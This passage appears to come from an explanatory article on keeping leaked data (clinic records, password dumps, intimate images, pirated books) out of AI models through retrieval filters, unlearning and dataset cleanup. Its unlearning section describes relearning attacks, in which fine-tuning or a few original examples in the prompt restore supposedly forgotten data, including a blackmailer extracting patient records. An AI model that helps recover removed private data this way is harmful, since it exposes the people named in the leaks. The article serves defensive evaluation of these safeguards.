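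Some leaks, however, have a recognisable form. Patient files have standard headings, and a password dump has thousands of lines in the same layout. The biology results are more encouraging for leaks like these.

### Filters at retrieval

O'Brien and colleagues also tested giving filtered models the missing text. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. An additional safeguard, applied after training, made it harder for the models to use the supplied text, but none of the defences withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning.

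A developer that removes the clinic's records from training therefore gains little if its chatbot can fetch them from the forum. The developer needs a second filter that screens the pages a search returns before the model reads them.

This filter's task is easier because it has to check perhaps ten pages at a time, which lets the developer use a larger model. In Uppala's medical test, the general-purpose model GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of the personal details, compared with 82 per cent for Privacy Filter. When someone asks about a private person's illness, illicit pages should also be far more common among the results than on the web as a whole. If one in 20 results were illicit, about 83 per cent of the pages flagged by the filter in the worked example would be illicit.

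The developer can also act on a complaint within minutes, without retraining the model, and it doesn't have to apply the same rule to everyone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material in separate databases that only trusted users can search, which would suit reporters working on the law-firm files.

Such a filter can miss a copy posted at a new address. It has no effect on files that users upload, or on people who download a model and connect it to their own search tool.

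### Unlearning

If a model has already memorised the clinic's records, the reliable remedy is to retrain it without them, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning is meant to be a cheaper substitute. The developer adjusts the trained model's weights until the model does badly on the material it should forget but still does normally on a sample of what it should keep. The developer has to know what to remove, so unlearning can't deal with leaks that nobody has identified.

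Most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge more than they remove it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts and then asked about the others. With leading methods, the models recovered more than 88 per cent of what they had supposedly forgotten. If the other facts had really been removed, this training should not have brought them back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a separate evaluation that found unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training.

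More recent work is only somewhat better. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports retraining 11 versions of an open model from Meta that had undergone unlearning. With two of the unlearning methods, the model regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some versions regained little, but only because unlearning had badly damaged their general performance. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored almost perfectly on a test that uses invented authors, but it too did worse when the researchers fine-tuned the model once on the removed text. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted such fine-tuning better than several older methods but still fell short of training the model again without the data.

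Only some of these failures matter for leaked data. Someone who fine-tunes a model on the clinic's records already has them, so recovering them from the model tells him nothing new. But a blackmailer with ten patients' files could use them to extract the rest. *PrivUn* (2026) warns that a few original examples can restore forgotten information, sometimes just by being included in the prompt, and that the usual benchmarks don't test for this. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task also sometimes undoes the unlearning by accident.

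Unlearning may still be worthwhile as a backup to refusals in a hosted chatbot whose users can't change its weights. It offers little protection once anyone can download the model. Unlearning would also be weak evidence that a model is anonymous under the European Data Protection Board's test.

### Copies and reports that remain

Removing a leaked file doesn't remove what other people have written about it. A developer could delete all of the Panama Papers from its data, and its model would still learn that Nawaz Sharif lost office, because newspapers, encyclopedias and court records report it. To keep the model from learning about the leak, the developer would have to delete those too, and the model could then no longer explain recent Pakistani politics. Developers who exclude the original documents but admit reports about them accept that the model will still learn what was reported.

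A model can also learn more from short quotations than one might expect. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases quoted in some of the English pages it was trained on.

Private facts survive less often, but are harder to deal with when they do. If a patient sues her clinic over a hack, the judgment may describe her illness. If a newspaper exposed an Ashley Madison user, his name is now in a lawfully published article. A filter for illicitly obtained documents should let both through, so limits on the system's answers become the main protection.

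Copies of the file can also persist. CommonPool distributes links instead of pictures, and by April 2025 about a fifth of the links in the audited sample had stopped working. Deleting a picture at its source keeps it from later users of the dataset, unless another site has a copy, but earlier users may still have it and the caption remains in the dataset. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, a similar dataset, one of its creators replied that removing them was up to the site that hosted the images. LAION withdrew the whole dataset in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a version without the links to that material eight months later.

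### What is feasible in each case

| Test case | Most useful methods | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic records | Detect the format of patient files; mask names; block known copies from search | Reposts in an unusual format; details that identify a patient without her name |
| Law-firm files | Match documents against a copy of the leak | Translations and summaries; facts in news reports |
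| Password dump | Detect the layout of the list; skip known sites | Single passwords scattered through other text |
| Intimate image | Match against fingerprints that the person shown has supplied; exclude sexual images generally | Pictures nobody has reported; pictures the classifier misses |
| Pirated novel | Skip pirate sites; match against the published text | Translations; passages too short to match |

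The novel is the easiest to find, because the publisher can supply a perfect copy for matching. But a pirated copy and a licensed one contain the same words, so the developer also needs purchase records to know which to keep. The password dump is nearly as easy to find, and a developer loses little by removing everything that looks like it, because few useful documents do.

Developers could also remove most of the original law-firm files, since a famous leak is easy to obtain and match. But the reasons to remove them are weaker than in any other case, and the most important facts would remain.

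The intimate image is the hardest to identify by origin, because a picture someone published willingly can look just like one posted for revenge. The developer can avoid having to tell them apart by excluding all sexual images of real people. This would remove a great deal of lawful material, but most general-purpose systems have little need for it. The same approach works for the clinic's records. The developer can exclude everything that looks like an identifiable patient's file, unless it comes from a source with permission to share it, without having to prove that a particular file was stolen.
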